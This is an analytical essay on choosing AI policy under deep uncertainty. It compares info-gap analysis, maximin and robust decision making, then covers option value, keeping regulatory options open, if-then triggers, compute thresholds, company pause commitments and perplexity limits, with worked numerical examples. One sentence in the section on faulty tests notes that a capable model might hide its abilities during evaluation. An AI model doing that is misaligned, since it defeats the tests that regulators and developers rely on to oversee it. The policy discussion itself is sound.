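The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich has argued since 2006 that info-gap analysis is neither new nor suited to severe uncertainty. His 2007 paper, *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty*, uses a game to prove that info-gap analysis is a special case of maximin. The decision-maker names a policy and a distance h, and nature then picks the worst departure within that distance. The decision-maker scores h if the policy still meets the requirement and 0 if it doesn't. With safeguards and a requirement of 50, naming 0.38 scores 0.38 and naming 0.40 scores 0. The maximin choice in this game is the most robust policy.

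Ben-Haim replies that the two methods serve different purposes. Maximin shows how bad the worst case would be, so it suits people who can identify a meaningful one. When they can't, info-gap analysis measures how far their models can err before the outcome becomes unacceptable. Sniedovich (2010) writes in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* that Ben-Haim has wavered between accepting the proof and denying that his method is a kind of maximin.

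The proof undercuts the claim that info-gap theory is radically different from everything before it, but info-gap analysis and maximin can still give different advice. In the running example, maximin applied to the scores selects the halt, while info-gap analysis selects safeguards if people require a score of 50. The difference comes from the required result, which ordinary maximin doesn't use.

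Sniedovich's other objection is more serious. An info-gap analyst searches outwards from a single estimate and stops at the smallest departure that makes the policy fail its requirement, so nothing beyond that point affects the answer. Under severe uncertainty the estimate may be little better than a guess, and the analyst may be testing policies under conditions far from the real ones. Sniedovich compares this to judging all of Australia by a small area around one conservation park.

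The 2007 paper illustrates the problem using the example of an investor who splits money between two assets and requires a value of 10 per unit invested. If the estimated future values are 16 and 14, the most robust plan puts 60% into the first asset and has a robustness of about 7.2. If both estimates are 20, the most robust plan is an even split, with a robustness of about 14.1. An investor with no good reason to prefer one pair of estimates therefore has no good reason to prefer either plan. Sniedovich adds that if the estimates are good enough to rely on, the uncertainty was not severe in the first place.

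Sniedovich (2012) repeated the charge in *Fooled by Local Robustness*, published in *Risk Analysis*, and Ben-Haim replied in the same issue. He wrote that all theories of robustness start from the analyst's models, and that info-gap analysis measures how much error in those models a decision can survive. The analyst can be confident over a wide area if the decision can survive a lot of error, and otherwise learns not to be confident. What counts as a lot is a matter of judgement.

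In the running example, Ben-Haim's reply works as long as only q is uncertain. At a requirement of 50, raising the best estimate of q from 0.05 to 0.15 lowers the robustness of safeguards and of having no new rule by 0.10 each, so their order doesn't change. The reply fails once c is uncertain too. Suppose people require 75 and consider errors in c and q equally serious. Starting from the optimist's estimates (c at 0.05, q at 0.02), safeguards are more robust (0.13 versus 0.10). Starting from c at 0.02 and q at 0.15, having no new rule is more robust (0.04 versus 0.02). Informed people could defend either pair of estimates, so the objection seems right for AI. Sniedovich suggests repeating the analysis from several different estimates, which would bring it closer to RDM.

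Some users of the method have tried to repair it. Sniedovich's 2011 review in the same online series quotes a 2009 paper by Hall and Harvey on flood risk, which assumed that values become less likely the further they are from the estimate. That assumption would justify searching near the estimate first, but it is a claim about probabilities, which the method was supposed to avoid. The argument was still going in January 2022, when Sniedovich posted *Review 2-2022* about a chapter by Ben-Haim.

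### Info-gap analysis and RDM on the same climate problem

Hall and colleagues tested both methods on paths for cutting greenhouse gas emissions. They used the climate model of McInerney and colleagues, with its 2,662 futures, to compare four strategies. The two methods led to similar but not identical recommendations. Hall and colleagues point to three differences between them:

- **The order of the work.** Info-gap analysts begin with an estimate and move outwards. RDM analysts begin with many futures and search them for failures.
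- **Losses and gains.** Info-gap analysis has one measure for shortfalls and another for windfalls. RDM analysts who use regret put a loss and a missed gain on the same scale.
- **Imprecise probabilities.** An info-gap analyst can treat a doubtful probability as one more estimate that may be wrong, as with q above. RDM analysts more often leave probabilities to the end and work out which ones would change the choice.

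The running example roughly shows how info-gap analysis can agree with or differ from counting the states in which each policy meets the requirement, as RDM studies often do. By this count, across the three original states, the halt comes first at a requirement of 40, followed by safeguards and then no new rule. At 50, safeguards come first, then no new rule, and the halt fails in every state. Info-gap analysis gives the same order at both requirements. At 95, the policy of no new rule succeeds in one state and the others in none, but under info-gap analysis all three fail because none has an expected welfare of 95 at the best estimate.

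A draft of the study said that neither method strictly ranks the options, and that both summarise trade-offs to inform people's judgement. Sniedovich objected that Ben-Haim's own books tell the reader to choose the most robust option. Both are partly right, because info-gap analysis does rank policies for any one requirement, but the ranking changes with the requirement. Sniedovich also asked why anyone would search near an estimate when a computer could check all four strategies in all 2,662 futures. That is a good question about this case, but the study's purpose was to compare the methods as people use them.

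### Nobody has applied it to AI policy

There appears to be no published info-gap study of AI policy. Ben-Haim's info-gap reading list, *Foundations and Philosophy*, includes work on voting, criminal trials and quantum mechanics, but no title on AI.

The closest work draws on RDM. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that AI companies' safety policies rely too heavily on prevention, and proposes a public registry in which companies, cloud providers and agencies would file their planned responses to specified scenarios. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, rated the capabilities governments would need in crises such as a loss of control or an AI-assisted biological attack. They used several decision rules, without weighting scenarios by likelihood, and most of the rules ranked mobilising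 institutions and acting jointly with other countries near the top. The main exception counted only capabilities able to stop a crisis outright. Under that rule, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, and containing a deployed model came first with 32%. Mengesha and colleagues rated only 13 of 65 capabilities and treat the ranking as tentative. The ranking also covers only what governments should be able to do in a crisis, so it doesn't help choose between safeguards and a halt.

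An info-gap study would be more practical for the details of a single rule, where evaluators can measure something. In the earlier formula, welfare under triggered safeguards, if AI is dangerous, is 5 + 75 × d × e, where d is the share of dangers that the tests catch and e, set here at 0.9, is the share of those that the safeguards contain. Suppose a regulator must choose between a familiar test that probably catches 80% of dangers and a new one that probably catches 95%, but the estimate for the new test is three times as unreliable.

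If the required welfare is 50, the test has to catch about 67% of dangers. The familiar test can be 13 percentage points worse than estimated and still meet that requirement, and the new test can be 28 points worse. But the new test's errors are three times as large, so its margin is only about 9 points after dividing by three, and the familiar test is more robust. If the required welfare is 58, the test has to catch 79% of dangers. The margins, adjusted in the same way, are then about 1.5 points for the familiar test and 5.5 for the new one, so the regulator should write the new test into the rule. The factor of three would be a guess at first, but evaluators could improve it by trying the new test on models in which they had planted known dangers.

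## Should governments write rules now or keep their options open?

Most of the methods so far treat the choice of an AI policy as a one-time decision, but a government can settle part of the question now and leave the rest until it knows more. The value of keeping a choice open until then is called option value. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and the French economist Claude Henry, in a paper the same year, worked out the idea by studying decisions such as whether to develop wild land. They concluded that if development can't be undone but preservation can, and better information is coming, society should be slower to develop the land than an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits suggests.

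### Waiting when one choice is permanent

The running example now has two periods of equal length, each supplying half of a policy's score, and omits the policy of no new rule for now. Suppose that q, the chance of losing control, is 0.5, that c, the chance of a danger that safeguards can fix, is 0.3, and that AI is otherwise benign. Going ahead under triggered safeguards is permanent because developers will release models that nobody can recall. The government can lift a halt after the first period, and by then research will have shown which state is true.

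| Plan | Benign | Dangerous but controllable | Dangerous and uncontrollable | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead with safeguards now | 90 | 80 | 5 | 44.5 |
| Halt for good | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Halt, then decide | 65 | 60 | 40 | 51 |

A government that must commit itself today should go ahead, which scores 44.5 points against 40 for halting. A government that can wait should halt first. It gets 20 points in the first period whatever happens, then takes the better option for the second period, which adds 45 points if AI is benign, 40 if safeguards work and 20 if nothing works.

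The gain comes from learning. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, writes the option value as the difference between choosing after the news and choosing on averages. For the second period here, that is

E[max(go ahead, halt)] − max(E[go ahead], E[halt]) = 31 − 22.25 = 8.75.

The first period of the halt scores 2.25 points lower than going ahead, which reduces the gain from waiting from 8.75 points to 6.5. If research has less than about a one-in-four chance of giving an answer in time (2.25 divided by 8.75), the government should go ahead at once. The case for waiting also depends on going ahead being permanent. If the government could go ahead first and still impose a fully effective halt on learning that AI was uncontrollable, going ahead first would be worth 53.25 points, more than waiting.

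When there is a chance to learn, a temporary halt is better than going ahead if q is above about 0.39, whereas a permanent halt is better only if q is above 0.55. This lower threshold significantly strengthens the case for caution, but people who put q at 0.1 should still go ahead. *Quasi-option value*, an OECD chapter on the same idea, reports only thin evidence on how much option value matters in practice. One study of forests in Costa Rica found that uncertainty justified more conservation, but that the value of the forest itself mattered considerably more.

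Sunstein turned option value into a principle for regulators, the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, which is a companion to the one for catastrophes. Under this principle, when a harm is irreversible and regulators know little about its size or likelihood, they should give up something now to keep the ability to prevent it later. The principle doesn't set an amount. In the example, they should give up at most 6.5 points, but calculating that figure required a probability for every state, which people lack under deep uncertainty.

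Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, calls irreversibility poorly defined, since time runs one way and every loss is in some sense irreversible. He distinguishes losing flexibility, which option value accounts for, from losing something unique, such as a species. Human extinction is irreversible in both senses. So is the death of a patient who might have lived to see a cure, at least for that patient.

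### When both choices are permanent

In the example, only one of the choices had permanent effects. The OECD chapter points out that in climate policy both acting and waiting do, because money spent on cutting emissions can't be recovered and warming that has already happened can no longer be prevented. AI policy is similar.

A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but not one whose weights (the learned numbers that make it work) anyone can download. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* notes that people can cheaply remove the safeguards from these open-weight models, and that thieves could steal the weights of other models. But any good AI would have done during a halt is also lost, including saving the lives that Bostrom counts in his timing model.

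Statutes may also be too hard to undo. In *Radical Optionality*, the legal researchers Winter and Bullock (2026) say that regulatory regimes are harder to change than people expect, and that in 2023 the US Congress passed only 27 bills that became law. Their example is the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, in which Congress tried to get ahead of home taping and which the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete. Executive orders, however, may be too easy to undo. President Trump revoked the Biden administration's executive order on AI in January 2025, about fifteen months after Biden signed it.

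Now compare passing a safeguards law at once with waiting to regulate, meaning that the government starts with no new rule and adds safeguards after the first period if the danger proves real. Leave out the halt and take q to be close to zero. If the law is permanent, passing it costs 10 points if AI turns out benign. If the harm from the first period does not carry over into the second, waiting costs 35 points when the danger is real, because half of the future goes by at 10 instead of 80. The government should then pass the law at once if 35c is more than 10(1 − c), which means a c above about 0.22. The other combinations work the same way:

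| Can the government drop the law after one period? | Can it still stop the harm after one period? | Pass the law at once if c is above |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | 0.22 |
| No | No | 0.125 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.125 |
| Yes | No | 0.07 |

The threshold is one in eight, as in the single-period calculation, both when the two mistakes are permanent and when neither is. Option value changes the threshold only when one mistake is easier to correct than the other. The exact match depends on using equal periods, but the general point does not. People who say "keep our options open" and mean "don't regulate yet" are assuming the first row, in which a bad law is the mistake that can't be corrected. Someone worried about open-weight models is likely to assume the last row.

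Legislators can partly choose which row applies by writing an expiry date into the law, so that it lapses unless they renew it. This moves the law from the second row to the fourth and nearly halves the chance of danger needed to justify it. However, a divided legislature might let a good law lapse by accident.

### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock's proposal is for governments to avoid overregulating in the short term while building up their ability to regulate well later. They make four assumptions:

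1. There is a real possibility that within ten years someone will develop transformative AI, which would change society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what good and harm they will bring, or how best to respond.
3. A technology this powerful, with military as well as civilian uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
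4. The institutions to provide that oversight take years to build.

They argue that the case for leaving AI to the market implicitly depends on doubting the first assumption. They agree that governments overregulated nuclear power and that people died because dirtier fuels were used instead. But hardly anyone thinks private individuals should be free to buy nuclear weapons. If AI becomes comparably important to national security, governments will step in, and an unprepared government is more likely to do so harshly or badly.

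Much like Sunstein, they argue against strict precaution on the grounds that regulation may do more harm than the risk it addresses. They add that research would go on in authoritarian countries, and that AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, as in the running example's fourth state. They admit that nobody can settle scientifically whether the benefits outweigh the risks, so they fall back on the rule of thumb that new technologies have usually been good for people in the long run. This rule is weaker than it sounds, because the historical record would leave out any technology that had destroyed the society keeping the record, and because the rule is a poor guide to a technology that differs from earlier ones in just the way people are worried about.

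The "radical" part of Winter and Bullock's proposal is its budget. They think governments should spend an almost unlimited amount of money and political effort on preparation, because even a 5% chance of helping the transition go well would be worth many times what they spent. This is an expected-value argument with enormous stakes, and Phillips-Robins's warning about small chances of huge losses also applies to small chances of huge gains. The argument works only if measures that fail to help do no damage. Winter and Bullock recognize this, and consider harm to innovation the only downside that matters.

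Their measures differ a good deal in how specific they are.

| Measure | Who would do what | Is it a specific rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Developers publish their policies for handling catastrophic risks | Yes |
| Reporting | Developers regularly send an agency safety test results and details of their security | Yes |
| Audits | Independent auditors check whether those policies are adequate and whether the developer follows them | Yes for following them; "adequate" needs a standard |
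| Whistleblower protection | Developers may not punish staff who tell the government about serious dangers | Yes, though courts would decide what is serious |
| Information sharing | Agencies share findings with each other and with allies | Not until a law or agreement sets out who sends what |
| Evaluations | Congress gives the government's AI testing centre a legal basis, a wider mandate and more money | Yes, for the government |
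| Security of model weights | Agencies write voluntary standards and make them a condition of grants and contracts | Only for firms that take the money |
| Hiring | Agencies pay more, hire faster and keep a reserve of outside experts | Only once a law fixes budgets or numbers |
| State laws | Congress does not override state AI laws until it has decided on a federal approach | Yes, as a limit on Congress |
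| Flexible rules | Agencies, not statutes, define which models a law covers, and some duties start only when a set condition occurs | No, it is advice on writing rules |

Reporting duties can be specific and easy to check. The Biden administration proposed one under which, by Winter and Bullock's estimate, about five companies would each have emailed the government every few months, and an inspector could have checked whether the emails arrived. Measures to build regulatory capacity can be just as specific, since anyone can see whether an agency has its budget and staff. But except for duties that start on a set condition, none of these measures limits what a company may build or release, so a developer could comply with the others and still deploy an extremely dangerous model.

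The advice on definitions addresses a real weakness of specific rules. SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek apparently spent under $6 million on the final training run for the base model behind its best system. An agency could have updated the definition, whereas changing the bill's figure would have taken another bill. The drawback is that agency officials, whom voters can't remove directly, would decide whom the law covers.

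In the two-period example, the benefit of these measures comes from what the government does in the second period. The optimist who puts c at 0.05 and q at 0.02 expects 93.5 with no new rule and 87.8 with safeguards. If the government prepares, learns the true state and adds safeguards where they are needed, the optimist expects 95.3, minus the cost of the reports. So the optimist should support preparation, even without believing that AI is probably dangerous. This argument is better than the one about unlimited budgets, but it holds only if the government can still stop the harm after the first period. If it can't, waiting gives the same 93.5 as never regulating, and preparation has no benefit.

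With the running example's other estimates, c at 0.3 and q at 0.1, a safeguards law now scores 78.5 and preparing first scores 73.75. Winter and Bullock would answer that someone with these estimates should still support their measures, because bans and moratoriums have no realistic chance of becoming law soon. That is a fair point about bans, but triggered safeguards are milder, and a legislature that has just passed a reporting law may feel it has dealt with AI.

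### Can preparation come too late?

Winter and Bullock's fourth assumption is also a problem for their own strategy. If institutions take years to build, a fast enough technology will arrive before they are ready, however early the work starts. Winter and Bullock discuss the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, who expects the American government to take over development of the most advanced AI in perhaps 2027 or 2028. They don't share his confidence about the dates, but if he is right, the strategy they published in April 2026 had between one and three years to work.

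A warning is also useless unless somebody has the power to act on it. Winter and Bullock deliberately leave out wider emergency powers because a government could use them to entrench itself or punish its critics. They point to the dispute between the Department of War and Anthropic, in which officials appeared to be using powers meant for wartime and foreign adversaries against an American company over a contract negotiation. The worry is reasonable, but leaving these powers out means that a government with excellent information could find a dangerous model and then have to wait for Congress. In a shorter article on the proposal, Bullock (2026) accepts that people who are confident that strict regulation is worth its drawbacks will think the strategy doesn't go far enough. One reader commented on the article that the harder problem is deciding when to use the option.

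Kolt and colleagues favour early action more strongly. They compare AI with an epidemic, in which closing borders works best before anyone has good data and does little once the disease is everywhere. The case for intervening can therefore weaken as the evidence improves. They say the losses from delay often multiply in such systems, while the losses from acting early often just add up.

Whether extra guardrails are worth their cost can depend on whether the damage they prevent grows over time. Suppose they cost 10 points a month, and a fault spreading through connected AI systems does 1 point of damage in the first month and twice as much in each month after that. Over five months, the damage totals 31 points and the guardrails cost 50. Over six months, the totals are 63 and 60, and over ten months they are 1,023 and 100. At ten months, guardrails that prevented the damage would be worth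 having even if there were only a one-in-ten chance of such a fault. If the damage stayed at 1 point a month, they would never be worth having.

So the argument needs evidence that a particular danger spreads. Kolt and colleagues list what to look for, mainly how tightly AI systems connect to each other and to infrastructure such as power and water. They want regulators to be able to tighten safety standards based on interim results from red-teaming (tests in which people try to make a model misbehave), without waiting for the final report. They also think there will be too many systems for people to oversee by hand, so some oversight will have to be automated. They offer these as principles for designing rules and leave the thresholds to later work. Kolt and colleagues observe that the main AI frameworks, including the EU's AI Act, have ways to adapt but don't specify what information should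 cause a change. They see some merit in that discretion, though it makes it hard for an outsider to tell whether a regulator is adapting or ignoring the evidence.

### Small steps and resilience

Dean Ball, the lead writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, is wary of early regulation, although he put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80 to 90% in an interview that the podcast host Robert Wiblin recorded in September 2025. He worries that a law could lock in the wrong rules. It might focus on rogue AI when the real danger is a few companies with too much power, and by restricting open-weight models it might make those companies stronger. He added that open-weight models might instead turn out to be terrible, and he doesn't claim to know. He would therefore take small steps now and put off the ambitious ones.

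Wiblin sums up the approach as choosing robust interventions that "we're unlikely to regret". Ball opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024. In 2025, after new models that reason step by step had impressed him, he supported SB 53, the state's lighter law on transparency. He changed his position as evidence came in, as people should under the option value approach.

"Unlikely to regret" is a looser test than minimax regret. Suppose a reporting duty lowers the score by 1 point and leads to no further action. If AI is benign, the duty scores 99, and nobody would much regret having passed it. If AI is dangerous but controllable, it scores 9, which is 71 points less than triggered safeguards, and people would regret having done nothing more. Checking that each measure is harmless doesn't account for the regret of leaving others out.

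Some of Ball's small steps go beyond paperwork, however. He worked on the federal framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA, under which companies that make genetic material check who is ordering it and whether the sequence looks like a virus. He acknowledges that if companies screen every order above 50 units of DNA, someone can order pieces of 49 and join them, so the government also needs intelligence work and systems for detecting outbreaks. Outsiders can check whether a company screens its orders. The rule is specific but doesn't depend on a forecast of AI, since it is useful whether AI becomes superintelligent in three years or thirty.

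Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that this kind of defence, which they call resilience, is the most neglected part of managing AI risk and "must become central". They expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to stay widely available, so they don't want to rely on keeping models aligned or out of the wrong hands. They also think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit how fast AI transforms society. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) described resilience as society's ability to keep adapting to new AI systems, through a three-step cycle that governments and companies can strengthen.

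Resilience matters in the two-period example because it makes harm easier to stop or repair. If hospitals can restore their records within a day, a model that helps criminals lock those records is still available, but the damage isn't permanent. For a law that nobody can repeal, being able to stop the harm later raises the value of c that justifies passing it now from 0.125 to 0.22. A society that invests in resilience can therefore wait longer before restricting AI than one that neglects it. Governments have been reluctant to make that investment, for reasons Narayanan and Kapoor discuss in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, and this weakens the case for waiting.

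"Build resilience" is general caution unless governments turn it into specific measures, such as DNA screening or a deadline for hospitals to test their backups. Resilience also does little in the uncontrollable state, where by definition no safeguard works in time.

### When waiting becomes the worse choice

These positions differ more on what would change the plan than on what to do this year. Nearly all are compatible with reporting duties, more testing and better-staffed agencies. The example suggests what to watch afterward.

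Waiting is worthwhile only while people are learning from it. If developers file their reports for two or three years and informed estimates of c don't change, the government is keeping open an option that it has no prospect of using well. The same is true if companies stop sharing what they know. Winter and Bullock note that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in software, and that releasing such a model without warning would probably have been legal. If a government first hears about the next such model in the news, it will have found out too late.

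Waiting also becomes a worse choice as harm becomes harder to reverse. One sign of this would be an open-weight model with a dangerous ability that defenders cannot counter. Another would be AI systems taking over the running of power grids or water supplies faster than operators can set up ways to run them without AI.

Faster AI research shortens the time between a warning and the danger. Kapoor and colleagues plan regular tests of whether AI agents can do open-ended research by themselves, partly as an early warning. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the papers that the agents wrote. If reviewers start accepting such papers, governments that were counting on years to prepare should plan on having less time. A plateau in AI capabilities would suggest they have more time, and Winter and Bullock say it would make most of their measures redundant.

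Without estimating any probabilities, a government can compare how quickly it could regulate a dangerous AI ability with how quickly the ability would spread. It can run an exercise in which an agency receives a mock report of a dangerous model, and time how long the agency takes to issue a binding order. It can also measure how long new abilities have recently taken to spread from the leading laboratory to models that anyone can download. If the order takes 18 months and the spread takes 12, regulating later would be too late for that kind of danger, so the government has to choose between a rule now and no rule that works. The spread time is based on past abilities, so it could mislead if the next one spreads faster.

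## Can a measurable trigger turn caution into a rule?

A government that keeps its options open needs a way to know when to stop waiting. It can choose a trigger in advance, meaning an observable sign that requires someone to take a stated action. In the rule against deploying a model that fails test T, the trigger is failing the test. The case for triggered safeguards in the running example has mostly assumed that test T works.

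### Planning to change the plan

Water planners have long dealt with this problem. They can't say how far the sea will rise in a century, and a barrier built for the worst case may waste billions. In 2013 the Dutch researcher Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues published a method for such cases called dynamic adaptive policy pathways. Planners work out the conditions in which each measure would stop working, much as analysts do in scenario discovery. They list the measures that could replace it and map the possible sequences. Then they adopt a first measure, choose the signs to watch (signposts), and set the value of each sign at which they will switch to the next measure (the trigger).

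Suppose a dike protects a town until the sea has risen 50 centimetres, and a barrier to replace it takes 20 years to build. If the sea rises one centimetre a year, the town must order the barrier by the time the rise reaches 30 centimetres. If the sea might rise two centimetres a year, the town must order it by 10 centimetres. In general, the gap between the trigger and the point of failure must be at least the response time multiplied by the fastest plausible rate of change. The town needs a gauge and an upper limit on the rate, but it doesn't need a probability for any particular rise.

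People in AI policy call the same idea an if-then commitment. If a model shows a specified ability, its developer must have a specified safeguard in place or stop. A technical report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how some developers define such abilities in advance, such as helping people with basic technical training make and use biological or nuclear weapons. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) proposes that public bodies do the same, with rules that automatically tighten access, bring in independent reviewers or suspend a system when a warning sign appears.

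These commitments suit deep uncertainty because people can make them without agreeing on the odds. Someone who is sure that no model will ever help a novice build a weapon loses little by promising to stop if one does, and the promise is valuable to anyone who expects such a model next year. In the running example, the optimist loses only 10 points.

A trigger has to meet four requirements to be usable:

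1. People can measure it, including people outside the company that would have to stop.
2. It comes early enough for the response to work.
3. It is hard to game, so a company can't avoid it without also reducing the danger.
4. It is tied to a stated action, so nobody has to decide what to do after the sign appears.

A tide gauge is easy to read, gives decades of warning and can't be talked round. AI has nothing as good.

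### What if the test is wrong?

In the running example, triggered safeguards score 80 when AI is dangerous but controllable, which assumes that tests catch every danger. Let d be the probability that they catch a real one. If they miss it, developers deploy the model just as they would have with no new rule, and the score is 10. Safeguards are then worth

10 + 70d

in that state. (The formula used earlier for robust decision making started from 5 because it also covered AI that nobody can control.) A halt scores 40, so safeguards do better only if d is above 30/70, or about 0.43. Someone who is certain that AI is dangerous but controllable should prefer a halt to any test that catches fewer than three dangers in seven.

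Few people are that certain. With probabilities of 0.6 for benign AI, 0.3 for controllable danger and 0.1 for loss of control, safeguards have an expected value of 57.5 + 21d. That is higher than the halt's 40 even if the tests catch nothing, because a halt gives up so much when AI is benign. But having no new rule has an expected value of 63, so safeguards are better only if d is above about 0.26, which a test that catches one danger in five doesn't reach.

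Tests can also flag harmless systems. Suppose that testing costs 5 points when AI is benign and that the score there is 95 − 50f, where f is the chance of a false alarm. At f = 0.1 this gives the familiar 90. If q, the chance of losing control, is close to zero, people should prefer safeguards to no new rule only when c, the chance of a danger that safeguards can fix, is above these values:

| Chance of a false alarm (f) | Tests catch all dangers | Tests catch 80% | Tests catch 50% |
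|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.125 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| 0.3 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.36 |

The one-in-eight threshold from earlier therefore applies to a very good test. Halving the share of dangers the test catches raises the threshold as much as tripling its false alarms.

A regulator who sets a stricter pass mark will catch more dangers but also flag more harmless systems. The table probably understates the harm from false alarms, because it leaves out their later effects. Mengesha points out that false alarms erode a trigger's credibility and create pressure to relax the standard, while missed dangers let harm build up unnoticed. Also, d may be lowest where it matters most, because a sufficiently capable model might hide its abilities during a test.

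### Counting computing power

Lawmakers have mostly chosen triggers they can measure. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53, the transparency law that Ball supported, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also uses 10²⁶.

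Computing power is easy to measure, because a developer knows how many chips it will run and for how long. The developer knows this before training starts, so the figure can be used to warn of danger before there is a dangerous model to test or steal.

The number of operations used in training is a poor guide to danger. Xavier notes that much recent progress has come from further training after the main run and from letting models compute for longer when they answer, so a rule tied only to the scale of training will miss some of it. DeepSeek's cheap training run suggests that better methods can also keep a capable model under the line. Meanwhile, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) cites an estimate that the computing power used to train models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. At that rate it grows tenfold in 20 months, so a developer that has just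 reached the European line will reach the Californian one in under two years, and both lines will soon cover models that nobody worries about. It helps that the European Commission can change its figure without a new act of parliament.

A developer that crosses one of these thresholds must assess its model, report on it and publish its safety policy, but none of the three thresholds by itself requires the developer to stop. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, explain that SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own published framework, though what counts as a violation is legally unclear. A company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in $1 million in about 18 hours. The compute thresholds are therefore useful for determining which companies must make safety commitments, but whether a company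 must ever pause depends on what it has committed to.

### Company promises to pause

Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the safety frameworks of the twelve companies that published them after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A framework that combined the best existing answer to each criterion would have scored 54%.

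One criterion was whether a company commits itself to stop development if it can't make its safeguards good enough. No company scored above 50%, and eight of the twelve scored 25% or less. The four that reached 50% had these policies:

- **OpenAI** commits to halting development at its critical thresholds, but doesn't address withdrawing a model already in use.
- **Anthropic** commits to pausing the training of more capable models, with weaker language about deployed ones.
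- **Meta** commits to stopping if its safeguards fail, but only if its model would "uniquely enable" the harm, so a danger that some rival's model already poses may not count.
- **xAI** writes that it "may" temporarily shut down a system if the risks are "material and unjustifiable".

These are the clearest "then" clauses in the industry, and xAI's is barely a commitment at all.

The "if" clauses are weaker still. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for putting numbers on their risk thresholds, and many use phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without defining "meaningful". No company gave a measurable standard for its safeguards, such as a limit on how often users can trick a model into doing harm. The companies have therefore left both test T and safeguard S in the rule largely unspecified.

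OpenAI's threshold for AI that improves itself is a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. An auditor could more or less check that. But if "several" means three, then before the company meets the threshold it will have made progress that would have taken 15 months at the 2024 pace, so the warning may come too late to be much use.

A company can also change its thresholds. xAI's draft framework set specific thresholds for cyberattacks, and its Grok 4 model exceeded them. The final framework, released in August 2025, left them out. Anthropic and OpenAI both allow themselves to judge their safeguards partly by what competitors do. This is understandable, since stopping alone may achieve little, but it lets one careless company lower the standard for all of them.

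The study has limits. It scored only documents, so a careful company with a vague framework would score badly. It checked whether a commitment existed, but not whether the threshold was any good. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, the Emirati company that came third. Anthropic also replaced the policy in question in February 2026. None of this changes the main finding much, because outsiders need a written commitment to check compliance.

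Better drafting would not make every ability measurable. The newsletter Understanding AI describes how MMLU, a popular test, lost its value. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can legitimately score much above 93%, and a trigger set at 95% would never have gone off. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from the evaluator METR, reports that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research are also getting harder to measure. A regulator who writes a particular test into a law should expect to replace the test often.

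### A limit on perplexity

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a measure that doesn't wear out in this way. A model's first stage of training, pretraining, teaches it to predict text. If p is the probability the model gave to each word that came next, its loss is the average of −ln p, and its perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A lower perplexity means better predictions, and a model with a perplexity of 4 is as unsure as someone choosing among four equally likely words.

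Pachocki suggested that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. In the passage Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, he says that publishing OpenAI's figures gave competitors a clearer picture of the company, but that the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. A week later, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they would loosen the limits as confidence in safeguards grows.

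A perplexity limit has advantages as a trigger. A developer can calculate perplexity on any text without deciding what "meaningful" means, and can do so before training the model further or releasing it. The required action, not crossing the limit, is also definite. But nobody has yet said what milestone would allow a developer to cross it.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the drawbacks in detail.

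Loss doesn't measure what a model learns in the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which developers reward it for solving problems. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a combined scale of capability and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A loss limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 first and allowed o3, the more capable model.

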